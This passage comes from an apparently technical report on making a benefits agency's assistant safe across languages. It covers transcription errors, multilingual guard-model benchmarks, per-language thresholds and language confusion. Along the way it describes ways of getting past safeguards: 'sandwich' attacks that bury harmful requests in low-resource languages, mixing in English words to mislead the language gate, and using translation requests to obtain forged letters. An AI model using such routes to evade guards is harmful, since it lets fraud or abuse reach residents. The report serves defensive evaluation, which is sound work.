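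A recogniser's word error rate may be a poor guide to *k*, because it can be higher on harmful speech, where accuracy matters most for safety. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, took 100 harmless synthetic conversations in English and made 24,000 variants, each with one harmful turn. The larger of two versions of the Whisper recogniser had an error rate of 1.45 per cent on harmless turns and 1.95 per cent on harmful ones. The smaller version's rates were 3.01 and 5.27 per cent.

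A text model then scored each conversation for safety from 0 to 1. Ivry and Watanabe measured the model's sensitivity as the drop in average score when a conversation contained a harmful turn, using the smallest drop across five severity levels. The drop was 0.457 with perfect transcripts but 0.282 with the larger recogniser's transcripts, a loss of more than a third, even though that recogniser made fewer than two errors per hundred words. They suggest that the harm rests on very few words, which a small error can erase. That is plausible, though the experiment doesn't trace the loss to particular words. The smaller recogniser did no worse (0.288) despite making more than twice as many errors on the harmful turns, which is another reason to distrust word error rate as a measure of safety.

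### Error rates by language

An average error rate over languages is of little use, even as a rough guide. When Ye and colleagues tested three small models on recordings in 18 languages, error rates varied widely between languages.

| Language | TikTok's model | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Spanish | 6.2% | 33.7% | 9.5% |
| Turkish | 20.4% | 76.0% | 16.5% |
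| Arabic | 45.5% | 70.3% | 22.1% |
| Average of all 18 | 13.5% | 41.2% | 16.0% |

An agency that compared recognisers only on English would choose Qwen's model, which gets about a third of Spanish words wrong. TikTok's model has the best average but twice Gemma's error rate in Arabic. Haitian Creole isn't among the 18 languages. Ye and colleagues also explain that training data can lose smaller languages because automatic filters tend to keep clean recordings in well-resourced languages, so the size of the original collection overstates how much data the model learned from.

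Product descriptions also need careful reading. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's live translation model accepts more than 70 languages as input but produces only 13. A scope statement that copied "70 languages" from the advertisement would overstate the number of output languages.

Published results for reading text in images often lack even this detail. Ye and colleagues, for example, break speech errors down by language but give a single score for each test of text in images. The agency would have to test its own text recogniser, and could also check whether it drops accents. If the recogniser reads the Haitian Creole "lèt" (letter) as "let", it produces an English word, and the gate is less likely to reject the message.

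### Words that vanish from mixed speech

Mixed-language speech adds an error that is hard to see in any overall score. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of natural speech from online videos and podcasts in 16 African languages and varieties, most of it mixed with English, and had bilingual speakers transcribe it. They tested five speech recognisers on 12 of the languages. The best, Sahara V2.5, averaged a word error rate of 36 per cent, and none got below 24 per cent in any language. Intron, where the three researchers work, makes Sahara, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

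Reading the transcripts gave the more important result for a safety check. In one Swahili recording, a builder uses the English phrase "plaster work" several times. Omnilingual LLM 7B, a recogniser that nominally covers more than 1,600 languages, produced a fluent Swahili transcript but omitted the phrase every time. The other three systems whose transcripts were inspected kept it. Someone who read only Omnilingual's transcript would have no reason to suspect an omission.

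Overall word error rate hides this because most of the words are in the main language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one word in ten of a Spanish recording is English. A recogniser that gets 5 per cent of the Spanish words wrong and drops every English word has an error rate of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

Another recogniser that gets 15 per cent of words wrong in both languages scores slightly worse overall, yet it keeps 85 per cent of the English. Ashungafac and colleagues recommend scoring the embedded words separately but haven't yet done so. They present the builder's recording as representative but don't count how often such deletions occur.

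For the benefits assistant, this failure would defeat the language gate as well as the classifier. Suppose a resident says, "Recibí una carta about my food stamps, ¿qué hago?" and the recogniser transcribes it as "Recibí una carta, ¿qué hago?" The transcript is entirely in Spanish and the spoken-language detector probably also reports Spanish, so the gate accepts a mixed-language message that the scope excludes. If the dropped words were the harmful part, the classifier would miss them, but a model that processed the original audio would still receive them.

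One possible safeguard uses the word timings that many recognisers record. The gate can look for stretches where the voice detector found speech but the transcript has no words, and treat any recording with such a stretch as unplaced. This would need testing, because a recogniser can also extend its word timings across the gap, which would hide it.

The published error rates are also optimistic, because every system in the comparison received the main language of each recording in advance. Ashungafac and colleagues point out that real products rarely have this information, so the results don't show how well the systems would perform if they had to detect the language first.

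### Guard models that listen or look directly

If conversion loses this much, the agency might prefer a guard model that processes the audio or image directly. The evidence for audio is recent and inconclusive.

Ye and colleagues compared the two designs on TikTok content from more than 100 regions. One version of their moderation model took a transcript and some information about the post as input, and the other took the audio in place of the transcript. They measured PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.12 on the sexual-content test and 0.08 on the violence test.

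| Input to the model | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, language model not retrained | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, whole model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Access to the audio improved moderation of sexual content but made almost no difference for violence until Ye and colleagues retrained the whole model. They acknowledge that the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from tone and background sound, from avoiding transcription errors, or from the extra training. Better transcription also didn't guarantee better moderation. With the same training budget, a version trained mainly to transcribe had a speech error rate of 20 per cent, against 30 per cent for a version trained more on reasoning about sound, but it scored lower on sexual content (0.459 against 0.565).

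Kang and colleagues had better results with transcripts. Their system, AudioGuard, transcribes speech with Whisper and passes the text to a small classifier, while a second classifier detects risky sounds and voices. On the words alone, the transcript classifier was about level with Gemini 3 given the audio directly on one part of their benchmark (93.6 per cent accuracy against 93.4) and ahead on another (95.9 against 90.2). On an outside benchmark, Omni-SafetyBench, it was well behind a small Gemma model (84.9 against 96.0). The sound classifier had a much larger lead over Gemini 3, correctly identifying risky voices in 83 per cent of the speech clips against 36 per cent.

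Kang and colleagues' detector has that lead partly because they trained it for this task and only prompted the general models. Some of the figures also conflict. On one set of recordings, the whole system scores 89 per cent, but the sound detector alone scores 79 per cent. An answer counts as correct only if both the sound and the content are right, so the combined score can't be higher than the score for either part. The results still broadly support the design of checking words in a transcript and using a separate detector for what the transcript leaves out.

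Ivry and Watanabe's results fall between the two. In their main comparison, a text judge given perfect transcripts did far better than any audio model, but with Whisper's transcripts it was about level with the best audio model, which scored 0.280. Giving the audio models a transcript along with the sound helped some but not others. The ranking is fragile, because a second comparison in the same paper gave several of the audio models quite different scores. The speech was synthetic and entirely in English.

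None of these comparisons gives the agency a reason to drop the transcript check, and a direct guard would need its own tests in every language. A sound detector is a sensible addition if the model receives the original audio. If it receives only the transcript, tone and background noise can't influence its answer, so the detector is useful mainly for noticing threats and people in distress.

### What a safety case can claim for a converted channel

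The claim has to state whether the assistant receives only converted text or the original recording or photo. If it receives only converted text, some of the agency's evidence from typed English and Spanish still applies, provided the converted text resembles what residents type. It often won't, because transcripts contain misheard words and may lack punctuation. Kang and colleagues raised their classifier's accuracy on speech from 90.2 to 93.6 per cent by training it on text that they had turned into speech and back again. If the assistant receives the original, the typed tests are at most evidence about the text check, and the model needs its own refusal tests on recordings or photos.

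In either case, the converter becomes another component in the overlap that limits the scope. The agency would need several kinds of test that typed text doesn't require:

- *Survival of the cue.* Speakers of each language mark the words or details that make a test request harmful, and the agency counts how often they survive conversion.
- *Mixed speech.* The agency scores English words in Spanish recordings separately, and the reverse.
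- *Real conditions.* The recordings come from residents' own phones, with ordinary noise and a range of accents, and the photos include creased and badly lit letters.
- *Meaning outside the words.* The tests include tone, ticked boxes, and pairs of image and question that are harmful only together.
- *Failed conversion.* When the converter returns nothing, the product sends the input to the fallback. An empty transcript must never count as a safe one.

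Synthetic speech is an easy way to start testing, but it is a poor substitute for real recordings. OpenAI used it to convert its text safety tests for GPT-4o into audio, and the results changed little: 93 per cent of answers were rated not unsafe, compared with 95 per cent in text. But OpenAI warned that such tests may miss intonation, background noise and cross-talk. When Kang and colleagues added background noise to their own test clips, AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83 to 79 per cent.

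The agency should also test the whole chain, even if it has tested each part. Suppose the cue survives in 285 of 300 recordings, and the classifier catches 270 of 300 harmful transcripts that contain it. Multiplying these rates again gives an estimated recall of 86 per cent. Allowing for chance, the lower bounds for the two steps are about 92 and 87 per cent, which multiply to only 80 per cent. Even that figure assumes the classifier does as well on real transcripts as on the test set. If the agency instead ran 300 recordings through both steps and caught 257, the lower bound would be about 82 per cent, with half as many tests and without that assumption.

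Recall still measures only the check, while the agency's safety claim is about harmful requests that the assistant complies with, and the model may refuse some that the check misses. To extend its 1 per cent limit to spoken Spanish, the agency would need to test the finished product on 300 spoken requests of each kind and get no harmful answers.

Photographs of the agency's own letters would be the easiest channel to open first, because the agency knows their wording and layout and can compare the recognised text with its own copy. Spoken Spanish would come later. Spoken messages that mix Spanish and English should stay with a caseworker until the agency has measured how many English words its speech recogniser drops.

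## Which languages safety classifiers cover

Typed messages, transcripts and the text of photographed letters would all pass through the benefits assistant's guard model, so a language that the guard handles badly is a weak point in every channel. Under the intersection rule, the agency can't include a language in its scope without evidence that the guard works in it. The phrase "supports Spanish" on a product page may not provide that evidence, because it can mean several things.

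### What a guard model receives and returns

Many guard models are language models that developers have trained to give a verdict instead of an answer. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, describe a typical format, which they adapted from Meta's Llama Guard. The guard receives a block of text with four parts:

- an instruction to check the user's messages for unsafe content;
- a list of unsafe categories, such as violent crime or the exposure of personal information;
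- the conversation, between markers that show where it begins and ends;
- an instruction to start the output with "safe" or "unsafe".

Like any language model, the guard scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It outputs the one with the highest score. A product can instead use softmax to turn the scores for the two permitted answers into probabilities, as a language detector does for its list of languages, and block the message if the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold. Blocking whenever "unsafe" is the more likely answer is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Other guards also name the category of harm, give a score on a scale or write a short explanation.

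This input can contain more than one language. If the agency writes its list of unsafe categories in English and a resident writes in Spanish, the guard has to apply an English policy to a Spanish message.

### Three meanings of "supports a language"

A claim that a guard supports Spanish could mean that its underlying language model can read Spanish, that its safety training included Spanish examples, or that someone tested it on Spanish messages. The agency needs test results to know how many harmful Spanish messages the guard misses.

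A model can read a language and still miss most harmful prompts written in it. Shan and Yang gave guard instructions to SeaLLM, a chat model built for Southeast Asian languages, without training it further. It detected 15 per cent of the harmful prompts in a test covering English and nine languages used in the region, including Thai, Lao and Burmese. They then trained a small set of extra weights on 14,800 labelled prompts in the same ten languages. The resulting guard, SEALGuard, detected 97 per cent, and 99 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. A version with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion did almost as well.

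The 97 per cent figure may be too optimistic because the training and test prompts came from the same collections. The safe prompts also came from a different source than the harmful ones, so the guard may have partly learned to tell the sources apart. These problems don't weaken the 15 per cent figure as a warning that a model can understand a language and still be a poor guard in it.

Training data is a better sign of coverage, though not a reliable one. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) compared their guard with five others on RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of toxic language. They trained MrGuard on examples in English, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, but not in French, Hindi or Swahili. The table gives F1 scores.

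| Guard | Training examples | F1 in MrGuard's five training languages | F1 in French, Hindi and Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 30,000 English | 53.5 | 37.2 |
| DuoGuard | 1,679,000 English, 100,000 in other languages | 61.0 | 45.6 |
| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Unknown | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| MrGuard | 30,000 English, 6,000 in other languages | 91.0 | 86.9 |
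| WildGuard | 86,800 English | 65.4 | 34.3 |

GuardReasoner received safety training only in English, yet it beat DuoGuard, whose training included 100,000 examples in other languages. MrGuard did well in three languages that its safety training left out. An agency that chose a guard by the number of languages in its training data could therefore choose badly. Llama Guard 3 has almost no gap between the two columns, but only because it scored poorly in both. A guard may also score low partly because a benchmark counts language as harmful that the guard's own rules allow.

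### Tests on chat messages

Shan and Yang also tested two widely used products on ordinary harmful prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 59 per cent of them in English and 50 per cent in the nine other languages. OpenAI's moderation service caught 60 per cent in English and 29 per cent in the other languages. The smallest Llama Guard caught about 45 per cent in both English and the other languages. Google Translate produced the non-English prompts, so mistranslation may account for some of the decline.

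The larger Llama Guard caught 41 per cent of jailbreak prompts, and OpenAI's service caught 22 per cent. Shan and Yang compare these figures with the results for ordinary English prompts. Because the two sets of prompts differ in both language and type of attack, the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to language.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests local harms more carefully, with about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. Grok 3 generated scenarios for particular countries, and native speakers checked whether they were realistic. Each scenario led to two harmless and two harmful prompts on the same subject, so a safety classifier can't separate them by topic alone. In one Swahili example, the harmless prompt asks how to register a charity in the Congolese city of Goma, and the harmful one asks for a fraudulent email that appears to come from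 the UN refugee agency's office there. Annotators corrected the machine translations and labelled the prompts.

Nearly half of the dedicated guards had an F1 score of 53.1 or lower in the African languages. Since about half the prompts are harmful, random guessing would score about 50. ShieldGemma 9B scored 53.1, which was better than the version with three times as many parameters. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts. The other guards, including PolyGuard, which its makers describe as a tool for 17 languages, were more likely to flag harmless ones. No dedicated guard averaged more than 33 per cent at identifying which of ten kinds of harm a prompt involved, although unfamiliar categories may partly explain the low scores.

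General-purpose models usually did better. One of them, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which its developers had adapted to African languages, scored 90.6 on the safe-or-unsafe question. Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with only 270 million parameters on their data and found it competitive with much larger models. An organisation with little computing power could therefore build its own guard for a neglected language, if it can pay speakers to check the examples.

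A general-purpose model can also fail to give any verdict. Azime and colleagues tested three such models as judges of other models' answers. For harmful prompts in African languages, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned a blocked or failed judgement 36 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in English. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about one in a thousand, both in African languages and in English. If the agency uses a general-purpose model as its guard, the product should use the fallback whenever a verdict is missing and never count the missing verdict as a pass.

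Mixed-language messages need their own tests. Yang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and a version that mixes several languages within each prompt. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 95.2 in English to 81.8 on the mixtures, and Aegis 2.0's fell from 86.7 to 45.6. Llama Guard 3 lost less than four points and MrGuard less than two. Because MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, the scores don't penalise false alarms and are easy to misread. With perfect precision, F1 depends on recall *R* alone:

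F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*)

An F1 score of 45.6 therefore corresponds to catching only about 30 per cent of the harmful prompts.

In a "sandwich" attack, the harmful request sits between harmless text in languages with little training data. Under this attack, Llama Guard 3's average F1 score fell from 77.1 to 8.7, so it missed roughly 95 per cent of the attacks. MrGuard's fell from 96.5 to 92.4. Few residents would mix languages in this artificial way. For ordinary messages that mix Spanish and English, the agency would need examples from bilingual speakers. None of these tests includes results for Haitian Creole.

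### Guards that check an agent's actions

An AI agent can call tools as well as answer, so some products use a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. The guard receives the user's request, a record of the agent's actions so far, and the proposed call. The benefits assistant would need such a guard if the agency let it open residents' case files.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether the language of a user's request changes a guard's verdict. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 steps from simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, of which 352 are unsafe. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's reasoning, the tool results, the proposed action and the correct verdict stayed the same, so the translation should not change the guard's verdict.

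Guards can also change their verdicts after trivial edits to a request. To measure this noise, Demirkiran and Ernstberger reran every step after altering only the spaces in the English request. They then subtracted the resulting rate of changed verdicts from the rate after translation. They also reworded the English requests in six ways to separate the effect of language from that of wording.

One study tested 19 safety classifiers, including a control that never saw the request. For the nine that had fewer than 13 billion parameters and gave interpretable results, the average rate of changed verdicts, after subtracting noise, rose as the language's resource class fell.

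| Language of the request | Resource class | Verdicts changed beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| French | 5 | 1.5 points |
| German | 5 | 2.1 points |
| Turkish | 4 | 3.1 points |
| Swahili | 2 | 4.2 points |
| Amharic | 2 | 4.4 points |

The published rates imply that three guards, ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, account for about three-fifths of the Amharic average, and that the other six changed about 2.5 per cent of their verdicts beyond noise. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG are among the four guards built specifically for agents, which as a group were more sensitive to translation than the general-purpose models. Amharic is the only one of the five languages with a non-Latin script, so the results don't separate the effect of script from that of scarce data.

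A changed verdict can block a harmless action or let a harmful one through. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, while every statistically significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. The table shows several guards' error rates on English requests and how translating the requests into Amharic changed those rates.

| Guard | Attacks caught, English | Harmless steps blocked, English | Change in attacks caught, Amharic | Change in harmless steps blocked, Amharic |
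|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 30.3% | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4% | 26.2% | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | −7.4 | −1.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | 7.1% | +0.3 | +1.8 |

Guards differ from one another in English much more than translation changes their results. Nemotron Nano 9B lost the most recall in Amharic, but it missed 46 per cent of attacks even in English. An agency would gain more by replacing that guard than by correcting its Amharic results.

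The pattern by size is only a tendency. TS-Guard is small but blocked more harmless steps in German, Turkish and Amharic. ShieldAgent, also small, blocked 44 per cent of harmless steps in English and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in the other languages.

The frontier models' error rates changed by about one percentage point at most. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant change in either kind of error. GLM 5.2 had one significant change: the share of harmless steps it blocked fell by 1.1 points when the request was in French. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't test either model on Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only frontier model they tested on all five languages, and its error rates didn't change in any of them.

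Gemini's result doesn't show that it understands Amharic. When the request was removed as a control, Gemini's verdicts on the original English set were identical in all 3,660 comparisons, so the record of the agent's actions was evidently enough to reach them. A guard that ignores the request would not help in a task where the verdict depends on what the user asked for, such as deciding whether a resident authorised the assistant to open a file.

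Averages also hide large changes on individual requests. TS-Guard blocked 12 per cent of the steps for one English request about hotels in Paris, and 92 per cent when the request was translated into Turkish. Long requests with numbered tasks were often affected. By contrast, rewording a request in English changed no general-purpose guard's verdicts by more than 1.4 points beyond noise. An agency that tests its guard only with English paraphrases could therefore miss most of the changes that translation causes.

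Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest two explanations. The first is that a translated request may look inconsistent with the record, which restates the English request in about 60 per cent of the steps. TS-Guard and several other guards changed more verdicts on those steps. The second is that the foreign language itself may have triggered the excessive blocking, since the guards that blocked too much mostly did so where nothing restated the request. This analysis came after the results, so the explanations need a separate test.

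The experiment has 1,220 steps but only 58 distinct requests, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their error margins are probably too narrow. Neither reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two AI judges and on translating the text back into English. The benchmark also keeps the attacks unchanged, so it shows that a guard can become less reliable when an honest user writes in another language, but not whether the guard would recognise a harmful request in that language.

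### The language of the policy

The language a guard's policy is written in can also affect the guard's verdict. Pakzad and Nissani tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a post for the software company Mozilla.ai, using questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot. They wrote 30 questions in English, with matching Farsi versions, and had three models answer all 60. Three guards then scored each answer twice, once against the policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi.

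Since the two policies have the same meaning, each answer should get the same score under both. Glider's scores, on a five-point scale, differed by at least two points for 78 of the 180 answers. A guard based on GPT-5-nano only judged whether an answer complied, and its verdict differed between the policies for about 27 of the 180 in an average run. FlowJudge's scores differed by two points or more in only three cases, but this consistency may reflect leniency. It gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of more than 4.6 out of 5 under either policy, compared with 3.55 from a human reviewer.

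The test was small, with one human reviewer and a single run for two of the guards, but it revealed that the policy's language is a setting that a list of supported languages would omit. If the agency translates its policy into Spanish, it has changed the guard and needs to repeat the tests, including those in English.

The post also shows why a general policy may be inadequate in any language. Advice to contact one's embassy is usually harmless, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest or deportation. Pakzad and Nissani recommend policies that name such risks and include examples in each language. They haven't yet tested whether these policies make the scores more consistent.

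### Why a model can fail most often in English

The guard tests above mostly found worse results outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found many exceptions, but despite its title, it measured whether models refuse harmful requests and did not test separate guards.

One study tested 61 model configurations from five companies' model families on MultiJail's prompts in ten languages, running each prompt ten times. According to the abstract, 22 configurations failed more often in English than in low-resource languages, while the list of contributions says that English had the highest failure rate in those 22. The pattern was clearest in Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 35.2 per cent of the English prompts and 18.8 per cent of the Bengali ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

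The 61 configurations come from 16 base models, most of them run with several settings for output randomness, so the 22 exceptions are not independent.

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues adapted a statistical model from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L*:

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

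The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's general tendency to respond safely (θ), adjusted for the language (δ). The second is the sum of the prompt's difficulty in English (β), the language's general difficulty (γ) and any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language (τ). The factor α determines how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. For example, if α is 1 and the first bracket exceeds the second by 2, the model responds safely 88 per cent of the time. If the language then adds 1 to the difficulty, the probability falls to 73 per cent.

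According to the estimates, Grok's result comes from low general safety, and most of its language adjustments favour languages other than English. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations made individual prompts look unusually difficult.

A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers in a language because it writes that language badly. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their answers were incoherent or incomplete, not because they refused. That protection could disappear when a developer improves the model's grammar. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how much poor writing contributed to the pattern they found.

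The Singapore-led joint exercise also tested models and found weaker jailbreak safeguards outside English. The combined results give the agency no basis for inferring the model's behaviour from the guard's, or the reverse, or for assuming that English is the safest language. The agency therefore has to measure both the model and the guard in each language.

### Setting a threshold for each language

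A guard's scores can run lower in one language than in another, even if it still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. One threshold for every language would then miss more harm in some of them. Suppose the agency tests its guard at three thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | English: harmful caught / harmless blocked | Spanish: harmful caught / harmless blocked | Haitian Creole: harmful caught / harmless blocked |
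|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 92% / 2% | 80% / 1% | 55% / 30% |
| 0.30 | 96% / 5% | 92% / 3% | 72% / 50% |
| 0.10 | 99% / 20% | 98% / 15% | 92% / 80% |

With a threshold of 0.50 for both languages, the guard catches 92 per cent of harmful English messages but only 80 per cent of harmful Spanish ones. Lowering the Spanish threshold to 0.30 removes that gap, but the guard then blocks 3,000 of every 100,000 harmless Spanish messages instead of 1,000. Such overblocking can also exclude people from a service.

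The same remedy doesn't work for Haitian Creole. To catch 92 per cent of harmful messages, the agency would have to block 80 per cent of the harmless ones, because the guard gives both kinds similar scores. Changing the threshold only corrects for scores that are too low or too high overall. If the guard can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones in a language, the agency needs a different guard, more training or a fallback.

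Calibration is a related adjustment. A score is calibrated if, among messages that score 0.3, about 30 per cent are really harmful. A guard can be calibrated in English and not in Spanish. The agency can fit a correction for each language, using two numbers *a* and *b* that it estimates from labelled messages:

ln[*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the original score and *p*′ the corrected one. With *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 1, a Spanish score of 0.30 becomes 0.50, so the product can keep a single threshold of 0.50 and block the same messages as before. Calibration also depends on how common harmful messages are. If half of the labelled messages are harmful but only one in a thousand real messages is, the corrected scores will greatly overstate the risk in real traffic.

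There is little evidence yet on how well per-language thresholds work for guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest them, or translating before classifying, as possible remedies for overblocking, but tested neither. Most of their guards produced only three possible scores (0, 0.5 and 1), which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. When they raised the common threshold so that only a score of 1 led to a block, the share of Nemotron 3.5's verdicts that translation changed beyond noise rose from 2.2 to 5.7 points, while TS-Guard's fell from 3.4 to 2.6.

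Separate thresholds also make the guard depend on the language gate. If the gate labels Spanish messages as English, the guard applies the English threshold of 0.50 and catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones instead of 92. An attacker might try to cause that mistake by adding English words. When a message mixes languages or its language is uncertain, it is safer to apply the lowest threshold of any language it might contain, and to test how many harmless messages this blocks.

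### When to list a language as covered

A vendor's statement that its guard supports Spanish is a reason to test it in Spanish first. To list Spanish as covered, the agency needs Spanish results for the exact guard, policy text and thresholds it will use. The vendor's own results could supply some of this evidence if they concern similar requests and give error rates for Spanish separately, not just an average over 17 languages.

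The tests should include:

- harmful messages in each of the agency's four categories, written by Spanish speakers instead of translated from English;
- harmless messages on the same subjects, such as a question about how to report a forged document;
- the assistant's answers as well as residents' messages, if the guard screens both;
- whole conversations, spelling without accents, and jailbreak attempts.

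The agency should choose its thresholds with one set of messages and measure the error rates with another. Otherwise, a threshold may fit quirks of the first set, which would make the measured error rates too low. If the guard catches 276 of 300 new harmful messages, the measured rate is 92 per cent and the 95 per cent lower bound is about 89 per cent. If it blocks 9 of 300 harmless messages, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 5 per cent. The scope statement can give these bounds next to the guard's version, policy language and threshold, so that reviewers can see what "covered" means.

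The required bounds depend on how much the safety case relies on the guard. At the lower bound, the guard misses up to 11 per cent of harmful Spanish messages. The product's failure rate would then stay below 1 per cent only if the model complied with no more than about 9 per cent of the requests the guard misses. As with the gate, the model's and guard's errors may be related, so the agency should also test the two together.

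The agency has no test results for the guard in Haitian Creole, so it should leave the language off the list. It can still run the guard on any Haitian Creole messages that get past the gate, since the guard may catch some harmful ones. But in the safety case, the agency should assume the guard catches none until someone has measured how many it catches.

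## When the model answers in an unrequested language

The language gate runs before the assistant writes anything, so it can't control the language of the answer. A resident may ask a question in English and get the answer, or one paragraph of it, in another language. Researchers call this unrequested switch language confusion. It can also affect the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer, which products often hide from users.

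In each case, text in an untested language enters a conversation that the gate has accepted, and the agency has no evidence that its guard model or graders can judge that text.

### Requested translation

A resident can also ask the model to switch languages. "Please write that in Haitian Creole for my mother" is in English, so the gate accepts it, and a model that can write Haitian Creole will probably comply. Its answer is then outside the declared scope, even though the model has made no mistake.

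An attacker could use the same route to get a forged letter in Haitian Creole. The guard model can still read the English request, which gives some protection. This protection is weaker when the request looks harmless and only the answer would reveal the harm, as when someone asks the assistant to finish a half-written letter in another language.

A filter that blocks requests naming a language would miss "in my mother's language" and wrongly block a resident who asks whether the office has a Haitian Creole interpreter. A translation request can also come at any point in a conversation. The agency therefore has to check the language of the answer.

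### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built the first systematic test of whether models answer in the right language. The test's monolingual setting has 2,600 prompts in 15 languages, and a correct answer is in the same language as the prompt. The cross-lingual setting has 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in one of 14 other languages, for example by ending "Reply in Turkish".

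The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which a language detector finds every line to be in the right language. The word-level pass rate takes only the answers that passed the line check and gives the share with no stray foreign words. Suppose a model gives 200 answers in Arabic. Twenty contain at least one English line, and nine of the other 180 contain a stray English word:

line-level pass rate = 180 / 200 = 90%

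word-level pass rate = 171 / 180 = 95%

Only 171 of the 200 answers, or 85.5 per cent, are free of both errors.

Later work doesn't always use these terms the same way. *TLPO* (2026) defines a word pass rate as the share of all words that are in the right script. If the 180 answers average 80 words and the nine faulty ones contain one stray word each, that measure gives 99.9 per cent instead of 95.

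The word-level check also has a gap that matters to the agency. For languages in Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so a Spanish answer that uses the English word "pending" to describe an application would pass. The answer would also pass the line check if the rest of the line was clearly Spanish.

The table gives line-level pass rates for five of the models tested.

| Model | Same language, average | Same language, Spanish | Same language, Korean | Requested switch, average |
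|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 98.6% | 95.7% | 100% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 98.3% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 99.0% | 64.0% | 58.2% |

Llama 3 usually stayed in Spanish but never answered fully in Korean, so an average over languages would have been of little use to the agency. The problem had almost disappeared in Llama 3.1 in the monolingual setting. Models had more trouble when asked to switch languages, especially on complex prompts, where GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 82.1 per cent.

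In the last column, a model passes when it answers in a different language from the question because the user asked it to. For the agency, a pass is a bad result, though the designers intended it as a good one. GPT-4o passed more than nine times in ten, so the agency can't expect a capable model to fail to switch languages on request.

The benchmark uses single messages in one language and cuts answers off at 100 tokens (words or word fragments), so it misses language switches that happen later in an answer or a conversation.

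### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose not to use the benchmark because some of its prompts call for a natural mix of languages and its detector makes mistakes. They instead asked models to translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. An answer counted as confused if it contained even one character from the wrong script.

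| Model | Answers with Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Most of these rates are low, and several of the companies have since released newer models. But a count of scripts can't detect a switch between English and Spanish, so the table doesn't show how often that happens.

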